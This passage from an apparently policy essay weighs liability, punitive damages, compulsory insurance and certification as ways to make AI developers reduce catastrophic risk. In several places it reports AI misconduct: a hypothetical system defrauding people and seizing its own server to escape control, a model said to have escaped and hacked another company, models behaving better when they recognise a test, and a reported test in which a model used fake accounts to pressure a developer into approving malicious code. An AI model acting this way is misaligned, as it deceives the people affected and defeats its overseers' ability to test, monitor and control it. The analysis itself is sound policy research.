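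The formula also fails if the developer can eliminate near misses altogether, because a court can't award punitive damages without a plaintiff. If a filter costing $20 million a year stopped every near miss but no catastrophes, the developer's cheapest choice would be to adopt the filter and precaution B, for a total of $200 million a year. The risk of catastrophe would then be 0.6%, the same as without punitive damages.

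In his interview with Filan, Weil says he worries that developers will prevent injuries without making a catastrophe less likely. He relies on the elasticity term to make an injury expensive only when preventing it would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. That gives developers less reason to concentrate on such fixes, but it has no effect once there are no more injuries. A developer might also try to hide a near miss, or offer the victims a very large settlement before a jury could hear the case.

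Some dangers may never produce near misses, because a capable system might hide its flaws until it was sure of escaping human control. Weil concedes that his scheme would not deter such risks and governments would need other policies for them. He hopes that many dangerous systems will act before they are sure of escaping. One might defraud people online to raise money and take over the server it runs on before anyone stops it, and its victims could sue. Ramakrishnan's example of a model that escaped and hacked into another company suggests that such incidents are possible. Even if one system gave no warning, a very similar one might.

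The number of near misses also limits how large a catastrophe the scheme can cover. Weil estimates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could account for harm up to 1,000 times the most that insurance could cover. With only ten, they would probably do little about the most extreme risks. The running example has five near misses for every catastrophe, so punitive damages against a developer with $20 billion could account for at most $100 billion of unpaid harm. A disaster that killed a million people and cost $10 trillion would require about 500 near misses for every catastrophe.

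Weil told Filan that a near miss doesn't have to happen, as long as developers think one is likely before a catastrophe. But if a system has more than a 1 in 500 chance of killing a million people, the expected harm is over $20 billion. The developer couldn't pay an award that reflected the whole risk, even if a near miss were certain, so the scheme works worst for the most dangerous systems.

### Estimating the risk in court

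To calculate N, a jury would have to decide how likely a catastrophe had been. Weil suggests that experts consider each way a model could cause one. For each, they would estimate the chance that the model was capable of it and the chance that it would do it if capable, then multiply both by the harm. The sum of the results would be a minimum for N, because there may be dangers that nobody has thought of. The jury would have to judge the risk by what a reasonable developer should have known before release.

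The results would depend heavily on tiny probabilities. At the $10 million per life that US regulators use, human extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, without counting future generations. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would add $80 billion to N, and a one-in-a-hundred-million chance would add $800 million. It is hard to see how a jury could choose between two experts who gave those estimates.

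Under existing law, damages for human extinction might even be zero. In almost every US state, damages for a death don't include the value of the life to the person who died. If everyone died quickly and painlessly, there would be no medical bills and no surviving relatives with losses of their own. Weil told Filan that he doubts courts would follow this logic literally, but he would still like states to change the rule.

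He also argues that juries don't need to be accurate as long as they are right on average. They already put figures on pain and suffering. But their errors don't cancel out when a developer can't pay the largest awards. Suppose that the correct award is $15 billion and that juries are equally likely to choose $5 billion or $25 billion. A developer with $20 billion would pay an average of only $12.5 billion.

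The economist Robin Hanson has suggested limiting juries' discretion with a formula that raises punitive damages as a case meets more items on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. In the Filan interview, Weil calls this formula fairly arbitrary and says many of the items don't have yes-or-no answers. He would welcome a better formula that juries could apply easily, but doesn't think anyone has one yet.

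In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects damages awards to vary so much that developers would learn little from them about which risks to reduce. Developers might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research. He would prefer the government to charge developers in advance, based on experts' estimates of the risk.

### Legal obstacles

An award of $6 billion for $100 million of harm is a ratio of 60 to 1. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far above a single-digit ratio would satisfy constitutional due process. A ratio of nine to one would limit the award in the running example to $900 million. The developer would then go back to taking only B, even if each precaution reduced near misses and catastrophes in the same proportion, because B alone would cost it $207 million a year and both would cost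 about $235 million. It would take both only if each award exceeded $2 billion.

The Supreme Court has sometimes considered harm that could have happened when reviewing punitive damages. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), it upheld a $10 million punitive award for $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim much more. But in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. Weil's awards would depend almost entirely on the danger to people outside the lawsuit, although in a near miss those people have not been harmed.

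Developers would also have to pay punitive damages even if they had not been malicious or reckless. In the Filan interview, Weil says that state legislatures could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, and that a statute might ease the constitutional problem by giving companies fair warning. He thinks courts are unlikely to make the change themselves. Many years ago, Polinsky and Shavell made a similar case for using punitive damages to correct weak deterrence, and courts did not adopt it. When legislatures have changed tort law, they have nearly always made suing harder. Weil hopes that if they consider banning advanced AI, making its developers pay for the risk will seem moderate.

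Victims might receive billions of dollars for risks that mostly fell on other people. To avoid this, Weil suggests putting part of the money into an AI safety fund.

### Making other developers pay

Friedman, a law student, proposes "shared residual liability". If a catastrophe cost more than the responsible developer could pay, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. He based the idea on state funds that protect policyholders when an insurance company fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, estimated from measures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

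Suppose five developers have $20 billion each, and one of them causes a $50 billion catastrophe. It would pay $20 billion and go bankrupt. If the other four split the rest equally, they would pay $7.5 billion each, and the victims would be paid in full. But the responsible developer would lose no more than it would without the scheme, so if its rivals didn't intervene, it would still take only precaution B.

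The rivals would have a reason to pay the developer to take precaution A. The precaution would cost the developer an extra $50 million a year, after counting its own savings, but would reduce the other four's expected payments by $150 million, so all five could gain from the deal. Each rival would save only $37.5 million, so none would pay for the precaution alone. They would have to act together and check that the developer took it. Friedman suggests an exemption from antitrust law to make such agreements easier. He also hopes that developers would share safety techniques with their competitors, which could make the race between them less dangerous.

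The method of setting shares could weaken these incentives. Computing power and revenue measure a developer's size but not how careful it is, so a developer that took both precautions could owe as much for a rival's disaster as one that took neither. Trout similarly criticizes the fees nuclear plants paid for government indemnity, which depended on maximum power output and gave operators little reason to improve safety in other ways.

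Moral hazard is another concern, because a developer might take less care if its rivals would share the cost. Friedman's simplest answer is to collect nothing from the rivals until the responsible developer has run out of money. He worries that this could destroy a company on the verge of an important safety discovery, or allow a less careful company to buy its technology. The rivals could instead lend the responsible developer money earlier, which it would have to repay.

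Sharing the cost would help most when a catastrophe was too expensive for one developer but not for the whole industry. The five developers in the example have $100 billion in total, only 1% of the cost of a million deaths. The other developers would also owe nothing until a court held the first one liable, so a plaintiff who couldn't prove negligence or causation would get no money from any of them. American courts might also be unable to make a foreign developer pay for a catastrophe it caused, or contribute its share when a rival couldn't pay for one.

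## Compulsory insurance

Weil's February 2026 scheme would make AI developers buy liability insurance, which Shavell also suggested for companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. A developer with few assets has little to lose from a disaster, but it would have to pay a premium every year, and it might pay less by being more careful. In theory, this makes premise 4 hold for disasters that cost no more than insurers can pay, which Trout puts at about $20 billion for one company. The theory has worked well for leaking fuel tanks, whose dangers insurers understand. It is much less clear whether insurers could judge the dangers of frontier AI, and many are currently trying to avoid AI risks altogether.

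### How a premium could change a developer's choices

Suppose the developer in the running example is strictly liable but has only $2 billion. Precaution B would reduce the damages the developer expects to pay by only $8 million a year, and precaution A by only $10 million, so neither is worth its cost to the developer.

Suppose the law requires $20 billion of cover and the premium equals the claims the insurer expects to pay. Real premiums are higher because insurers have costs and want a profit.

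| Precautions taken | Yearly cost of care | Total cost with $2 billion and no insurance | Yearly premium for $20 billion of cover | Total cost with insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| A only | $150 million | $160 million | $100 million | $250 million |
| B only | $60 million | $72 million | $120 million | $180 million |
| A and B | $210 million | $212 million | $20 million | $230 million |

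The developer now takes precaution B, as it would if it had $20 billion of its own. It would take precaution A as well only if the law required more than $30 billion of cover.

This works only if the premium depends on the precautions. If the insurer charged $200 million whatever the developer did, the developer would take neither precaution. Flat-price insurance can even make things worse, through moral hazard. An uninsured developer with $20 billion would take B to protect its own money, but it would have no financial reason to do so once an insurer had agreed to pay the damages at a fixed price. B reduces the insurer's expected claims by $80 million, but the developer would find B worthwhile only if it lowered the premium by more than $60 million.

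Insurers can also inspect a developer, require particular precautions, make it pay a deductible or refuse to cover it. An insurer that does these things is effectively a certifier, but it could owe billions if it approves a dangerous model, whereas an auditor might lose some reputation.

However, the insurer pays only what a court would make the developer pay, so insurance doesn't remove the need for premise 2. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) makes this point about California's plans for frontier AI, warning that insurance probably won't work without liability. For the same reason, a legal rule protecting certified developers from most lawsuits would remove most of an insurer's reason to inspect them.

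### What insurance might correct

Trout makes the most detailed case for using insurance to regulate frontier AI. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), would probably benefit from a mandate, although it did not fund his research. He starts by observing that if companies already take the right amount of care, insurance can only make them less careful. It does good when something else is making companies careless, the insurer is well placed to correct it, and the insurer's efforts outweigh this moral hazard.

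Managers often stay for only a few years and have to satisfy investors every quarter, so they have little reason to spend money on preventing a disaster that will probably happen after they leave, if at all. Compulsory insurance makes the risk an immediate cost, because the premium is due this year. Developers may also be careless because they are overconfident. The developer that moves fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger, whereas insurers have learned to charge more for risks they are unsure about.

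Safety research poses a different problem because a developer's rivals can use its discoveries without paying for them. Weil strongly supports liability but accepted in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that it can't solve this problem alone. An insurer covering several developers would benefit from fewer disasters at any of them, so it would have a reason to fund the research. American car insurers similarly funded an institute that tested how well cars protect people in crashes, long before the federal regulator did.

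Trout expects insurance to work best for catastrophic accidents that hurt people who aren't the developer's customers. He is less hopeful about deliberate attacks, because criminals change their tactics. Insurance therefore suits the invented case of the rogue agent better than those of the weapon and the theft.

The main sceptics Trout answers are Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who wrote *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* in 2022. They argue, among other things, that competition discourages insurers from making their clients safer. If one insurer pays engineers to fix a client's problems, a rival can offer that client a lower price. Trout agrees that this happens, which is partly why he would like one insurer to cover the whole frontier industry. Abraham and Schwarcz do accept that specialised insurers can be good at reducing losses.

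A more serious problem is that an insurer can save money by preventing lawsuits instead of accidents. Trout cites evidence that cyber insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging information hidden after an attack. He thinks strict liability would help, because lawyers can do less to defeat a claim when the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. Under negligence, an insurer covering every developer might even resist a new safety technique, because courts could come to expect all of its clients to use it.

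### Evidence from oil wells and fuel tanks

Texas is a good test of what happens when companies with few assets have to insure. A 2001 law required oil and gas producers to obtain bonds or similar cover for environmental damage, such as the cost of plugging old wells. Insurers based the price on a producer's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). From March 2002, each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence.

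Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small producers did much less environmental damage after the change (details are in the *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*). Violations of the rules fell by about 23%, and the number of wells abandoned by companies leaving the industry fell from about 16 a month to about three. Large producers' violations of water protection rules did not noticeably change, as one would expect if they already had enough money to lose.

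Much of the improvement came from companies closing. Among the smallest fifth of producers, 28% left in the year the requirement took effect, up from 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the figure stayed at 7%. The small producers with the worst records were among those that left, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. A mandate could similarly drive out small AI developers that insurers considered reckless. But the largest AI developers build the most capable models, so moving business to them might not reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

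The bonds Texas required were also too small, covering only a sixth of the state's cleanup costs in 2015 (Pulitzer Center, 2021). In 2025 the state still had nearly 8,900 inactive wells with no established owner (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Some companies also pass their liabilities on. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells are especially likely to go to companies with less revenue, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after a transfer. An AI developer might likewise sell a risky model to a poorer company, so a mandate would have to apply to whoever held the model.

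Underground fuel tanks provide better evidence about pricing. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required petrol stations to show that they could pay for leaks, usually with $1 million of cover. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that charged every station the same price, however likely its tanks were to leak. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois rescued its fund by raising petrol tax, but Michigan closed its own, so station owners there had to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks.

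*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared Michigan with neighbouring states that kept their funds. The share of tanks that leaked in Michigan fell by more than 20% relative to those states, which meant about 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years and saved roughly $400 million in cleanup costs. Owners had gained a reason to close or replace old steel tanks before they corroded.

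This is strong evidence that risk-based premiums can work better than flat fees. It also supports the earlier criticism of Scherer's victims' fund, which would not have charged riskier developers more. But insurers covering an AI catastrophe would lack the many past claims and the simple way to identify danger that tank insurers had. American tanks were still leaking about 6,300 times a year in 2010, and everyone knew that bare steel rusts.

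### Why cyber insurance disappointed its supporters

Insurers had a harder job with computer security. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would study claims to learn which protections worked, then offer discounts to companies that used them.

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that this mostly didn't happen. Few insurers test a client's systems in depth. Most send long questionnaires instead, and a company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly. Most then set the price by the company's revenue and industry, so improving security does little to reduce the premium. In the running example, this would be like charging the developer $200 million whether or not it took precautions.

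Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same from AI insurance, because AI systems are even harder to assess and there is little data about the harm they cause. Insurers may also not want detailed data, since plaintiffs could use an insurer's incident report against its client.

Trout accepts that pricing each developer's risk would be very difficult. His first reply is that insurers can require a precaution even if they can't price it. Tech Policy Press credits nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication, such as a password combined with a code sent to a phone, standard in the industry. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that insurers sometimes require it, but say insurers have struggled to get clients to maintain it properly.

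His second reply is that a crude premium can still discourage companies from doing dangerous things too often. The system in the running example earns $230 million a year. A flat premium of $250 million would keep it off the market, but with a premium of $200 million the developer would run it without either precaution. Flat premiums might slow the AI race, but they wouldn't make the developers who stayed in it more careful.

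They also disagree about a surge in cyber claims. Schwarcz and Wolff say that a wave of ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise. Trout attributes the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 to COVID-19, which moved office work into homes and gave criminals new openings. He points out that cyber insurance has otherwise been profitable. Even in 2017, when the NotPetya attack caused $3 billion of insured losses, insurers' losses were only about 32 cents per dollar of premiums. But COVID-19 can't explain an increase that began in 2019. And as Trout concedes, insurers can be profitable overall without charging careless clients more.

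Still, most cyber insurers have many clients, each too small to justify an expensive inspection. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention. A frontier developer would need much more cover than that, so its insurer might treat it more like a nuclear power plant.

### What nuclear insurers do differently

In the early days of commercial nuclear power, American electricity companies largely refused to build plants because they couldn't get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required plants to carry insurance, clarified who would be liable for an accident and promised government money for losses above the insured amount. Insurers pooled their money to provide the cover through American Nuclear Insurers.

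Trout considers nuclear insurance one of the best examples of insurers acting as regulators. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect the plants and score each one. A bad score can add a surcharge to the plant's premium. The scores match reports from the federal regulator and a safety index that the industry usually keeps private, so they do seem to measure safety.

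Insurers may also have judged the overall danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government-commissioned report from 1975 had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 study of actual incidents found that the insurers' figure was closer to the truth.

This is the best evidence that insurers can price a disaster they have hardly ever seen. However, insurers tend to charge extra when they are unsure, so they might have reached a high figure without knowing much about reactors. Federal inspectors were also checking the plants, so it is hard to know how much the insurers improved safety. The policies also cap payouts, and American Nuclear Insurers' cap has not grown much since 1957 after adjusting for inflation.

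### The market for AI insurance in 2026

Few insurance policies mention AI, so an ordinary business policy may cover an accident caused by AI even though the insurer never charged for that risk. The industry calls this "silent" cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most insurers' exposure to AI agents is still silent. The report's contributors include staff of insurers, brokers and AI developers. It cites a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

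Insurers are starting to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to do so, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS describes this as regulation "by withdrawal".

Some insurers have begun to sell policies that explicitly cover AI, but the terms vary widely. Trout and colleagues think companies could get billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if insurers share data about incidents and agree on safety standards. Insurers cooperated in a similar way in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new dangers of electricity.

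AIUC has written a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. It covers areas such as security, privacy and reliability, which matter to a business choosing an agent for customer service. An insurer could use a standard like this to decide whom to cover. But an agent that meets it could still run on a model that helps someone make a pathogen, so such a standard can't replace examining the model's developer.

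Catastrophe cover is even scarcer. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so they would probably not cover the blackout in the rogue agent case. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects that a few would sell a frontier developer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. He expects that nobody would sell more than about $500 million of catastrophe cover without government intervention.

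Existing law does little to change this. California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to carry insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the law also avoids an earlier bill's focus on liability. The governor had vetoed that bill.

### Two kinds of mandate

Trout thinks a badly designed mandate would achieve almost nothing. He contrasts two versions:

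| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| What the policy covers | Many harms, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can exclude most catastrophes | Insurers can't exclude infrastructure failure or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm |
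| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including a developer's own subsidiary | Only financially strong outside insurers |

Under the broad version, insurers would compete for small policies and learn what to charge from the claims they receive. That is a sensible way to enter a new market, but it doesn't work if the first claim is a catastrophe. The largest developers would use "captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive satisfies the law without involving an outsider who might object to a dangerous release.

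The narrow version would probably need a new institution because no existing insurer wants the business. Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could force insurers to jointly cover them, which would cost developers more. He prefers a mutual because its owners would benefit from preventing losses, and developers could lend it engineers who understand the technology. Developers might go easy on each other, so he would also require the mutual to have a strong rating from an outside agency that judges whether it has enough money.

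Cover of $2 billion would probably not be enough. In the running example, precaution B would reduce the insurer's expected claims on a $2 billion policy by just $8 million a year. If the premium reflected only expected claims, the developer would still take neither precaution.

The high prices insurers want could change this. If an insurer charged 10% of the maximum payout, the premium would be $200 million. B reduces the risk by 40%, so if the insurer cut the premium by the same proportion, the developer would save $80 million and take B. In the developer's decision, the extra charge for uncertainty would replace some of the harm that the policy didn't cover. But a mutual returns its surplus to its members, and if it did so in proportion to what each had paid, the developer would lose much of the reward for taking B.

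The mandate's effect would then depend more on the insurer's inspections and conditions than on its premiums. An insurer that could lose at most $2 billion would probably look closely at a developer's security, but it would have no financial reason to distinguish a $2 billion accident from a $50 billion one.

### Pricing a loss that has never happened

Insurers have dealt well with some rare disasters and very badly with others. Life insurers had used records of past epidemics to plan for pandemics, and coped fairly well with COVID-19. Companies that insured businesses against closure had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. Some believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts disagreed.

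The market for terrorism insurance failed more severely. Before September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks that month cost them $32.5 billion. They then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Trout and colleagues say the sudden loss of cover halted construction and grounded aircraft.

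Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they have thought of, even with poor data, but not one that has never occurred to them. This is fairly encouraging for AI, because researchers have already described many ways it could cause a catastrophe. He suggests requiring insurers to search regularly for new ones.

AI also changes much faster than pandemics or nuclear reactors. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months. Insurers may therefore learn little about this year's models from claims involving last year's. Trout and colleagues want insurers to test the systems directly, much as companies hire hackers to find weaknesses in their networks. Testing would help with ordinary failures, but insurers would still need to know how to convert test results into a probability of catastrophe.

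Another difficulty is that many claims could arrive at once. An insurer can cover thousands of houses because they don't all burn down at the same time. But three companies supply the AI models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one serious flaw could affect a large share of an insurer's clients.

Insurers could also run out of money. All US property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, the money they hold beyond what they already expect to owe. A disaster that killed a million people would cost about nine times that amount.

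### Government cover above the private limit

The government could act as the insurer of last resort for losses that private insurers can't pay. The effect on safety would depend on how it charged for the cover.

Suppose a private insurer covers the first $20 billion of the $50 billion catastrophe and charges according to risk, and the government covers the other $30 billion. If the government charges nothing for its cover, the developer still takes only precaution B. Victims would receive full compensation, but taxpayers would pay an average of $180 million a year.

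If the government also charges according to risk, its fee would be $300 million a year with no precautions, $180 million with B and $30 million with both. The developer's total cost would be $260 million with both precautions, compared with $360 million with B alone, so it would take both if it ran the system at all. But the system earns less than $260 million, so the developer would keep it off the market.

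Governments have often charged flat fees for this kind of protection. Careful companies get no discount on the fees for nuclear indemnity or on the per-barrel oil tax that finances the federal oil spill fund.

A government that refuses to offer cover might still compensate victims, or even bail out the developer, after a large enough disaster. Developers who expect this already have a form of free insurance. Charging them in advance would at least make them pay for some of the risk.

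A government could charge developers a fee even for the risk of human extinction. The fee would effectively be a tax on that risk, and Trout suggests spending the money on safety. Unlike punitive damages, it wouldn't require a near miss, a plaintiff or a working court after the disaster. But officials would have to estimate the same tiny probabilities that a jury would struggle with, and their mistakes would affect every developer. Trout mentions prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, as one way to set the fee, but thinks they need considerable work before a government could rely on them.

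## Whether certifiers can measure catastrophic risk and report it truthfully

Under premise 5, a certifier must measure the care a developer takes against catastrophe and report it truthfully, even though a certifier, unlike an insurer, might lose nothing by misjudging the developer. Certifiers can already check whether a developer follows its own safety procedures, and they can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous ability. Nobody can yet measure the probability that a developer will cause a catastrophe. Dishonesty may be easier to fix, since auditors in a large experiment in India lied much less once the companies they audited stopped choosing and paying them. But those auditors were checking pollution, which is much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model.

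### What a certificate could be about

A safety certificate could make three quite different claims:

- Process: the developer did what it should have done, such as testing each model before release and guarding its weights.
- Capability: the model can or can't do a particular dangerous thing, such as guiding a beginner through making a virus.
- Risk: the probability of a catastrophe is below a stated level.

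In the running example, a process certificate would confirm that the developer had taken precautions A and B. A risk certificate would have to distinguish a yearly risk of 0.1% from one of 0.6%, the difference A makes once B is in place. A court applying Hand's formula would most want to know the risk, but risk is the hardest of the three to certify.

Process is the easiest thing to measure, because an auditor can read records, interview staff and check that tests took place. Auditors are also getting better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators with this access can watch a model develop during training and follow the decisions about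 how to release it.

An auditor still needs something definite to check, such as a promise that a person will review every alert within an hour. A developer that promises only to "monitor its agents appropriately" can hardly fail an audit. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about loss of control are mostly too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra, who works at METR, would rather have evaluators investigate the risks like scientists than check the claims companies already make.

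If nobody knows which precautions prevent a catastrophe, a developer could follow every procedure and still be dangerous.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

A test can prove that a model has an ability, but proving that a model lacks one is much harder. When a test finds no sign of an ability, the testers may have prompted the model poorly, given up too early or lacked tools that a real attacker would have.

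The best public example of a direct test is a biology laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants, recruited around Boston, had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. A randomly chosen 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

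The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, though this difference could have been due to chance. Almost every intermediate step was also reached by a larger share of the AI group. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

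A certifier couldn't conclude from this that the models were safe. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. In the hypothetical weapon case, the families could prove causation from statistics alone if the model more than doubled the attacker's chance of success. The trial's results don't rule out an effect that large, even for beginners using 2025 models.

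The trial also provides little evidence about people with more skill. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, since novices may not notice a model's mistakes or know what to ask next. They left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so an attack would be harder than the trial suggests.

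Quicker tests can overstate how much AI helps. AI models outperform experts on some written biology tests, so a certifier relying on those tests would have expected the trial's AI group to do much better than it did. But a certifier can't easily repeat a two-month laboratory trial for every new model. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before this trial finished.

A test can also go out of date while a certifier is still designing it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the length of tasks AI can handle doubles about every 3.6 months, slightly faster than Trout and colleagues' figure. Their estimate is mostly for software tasks. At that rate, if a certifier took a year to develop a test, models could handle tasks about ten times as long by the time it was ready. AI capabilities in biology may not follow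 the same trend, but a certifier would have to keep checking whether they do.

### Models that recognise a test

To certify that a model won't escape its developer's control, a certifier has to know what the model will do as well as what it can do. A model that recognises a test might behave better during it than in real use. OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, according to the safety report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

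XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were being tested. If training made the difference, the newer models may deserve a certificate that Mythos 5 does not, but if they knew they were being tested, their results are weak evidence that they would behave well outside a test.

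Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software recognised the test and cut pollution until it was over. Researchers exposed the trick by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. A certifier could similarly compare a model's test results with records of its ordinary use, if the developer shared them. This would work less well for a model that behaved dangerously only in a rare situation that had not yet arisen. Establishing whether anything is wrong is also harder with an AI model, because it may treat tests differently without anyone having intended it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat.

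### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The nearest thing to a risk certificate so far is METR's review of a report in which Anthropic assessed its own models. The *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It states its main claims about misalignment in words rather than numbers. For example, it describes severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about as "very unlikely", and Anthropic as "somewhat likely" to prevent such misalignment from causing a catastrophe if it did exist. A court couldn't determine from claims like these whether the yearly risk is 0.1% or 0.6%.

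Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

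Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

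This would be a poor basis for protecting Anthropic from lawsuits, even if the guess is right. A certificate is supposed to reward care, but the review attributes the low risk mostly to the models' weaknesses. A more capable model could also make the guess wrong within months.

More access doesn't necessarily remove the uncertainty. METR saw extensive private data for its later work on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were still very unsure what to make of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might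 already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If evaluators with this much access can't be sure whether a model has crossed a warning threshold, they are unlikely to agree on a probability of catastrophe.

### Why certifiers have no track record

Ten years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that a certifier was good or that a liability law worked.

Suppose that a good certifier approves only developers with a 0.1% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, and a bad one approves developers with a 0.6% yearly risk. If each certifies five developers for ten years, the good certifier has a 95% chance of seeing no catastrophe and the bad one has a 74% chance. Someone who initially thought a certifier was equally likely to be good or bad should be only 56% confident that it was good after ten years without a catastrophe. They would need about 117 years without a catastrophe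 to become 95% confident.

A certifier could build a record by predicting events that happen more often than catastrophes. For example, it might forecast how many times a developer's agents will exceed their instructions over the next six months, and publish the result. This would show whether the certifier understood ordinary failures, but it would be useful evidence about catastrophes only if the same weaknesses caused both. Weil's proposal for punitive damages for near misses depends on the same assumption.

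Until certifiers have a track record, customers and courts will struggle to tell strict ones from lenient ones, so a developer that only wants the legal protection will prefer whichever certifier is easiest to satisfy.

### When the developer chooses and pays

Suppose a certifier earns $10 million a year from a developer that has skipped precaution A. If it refuses a certificate, the developer will take its business elsewhere. If it grants one, the truth will come out only after a catastrophe, which has a 0.6% chance of happening each year. Even if a catastrophe would destroy the certifier's whole business, worth $500 million, the expected loss from lying is only $3 million a year, less than the $10 million it would lose by refusing.

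The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that, under an early version of the state's certification bill, certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards. That version would have had certifiers audit their own independence.

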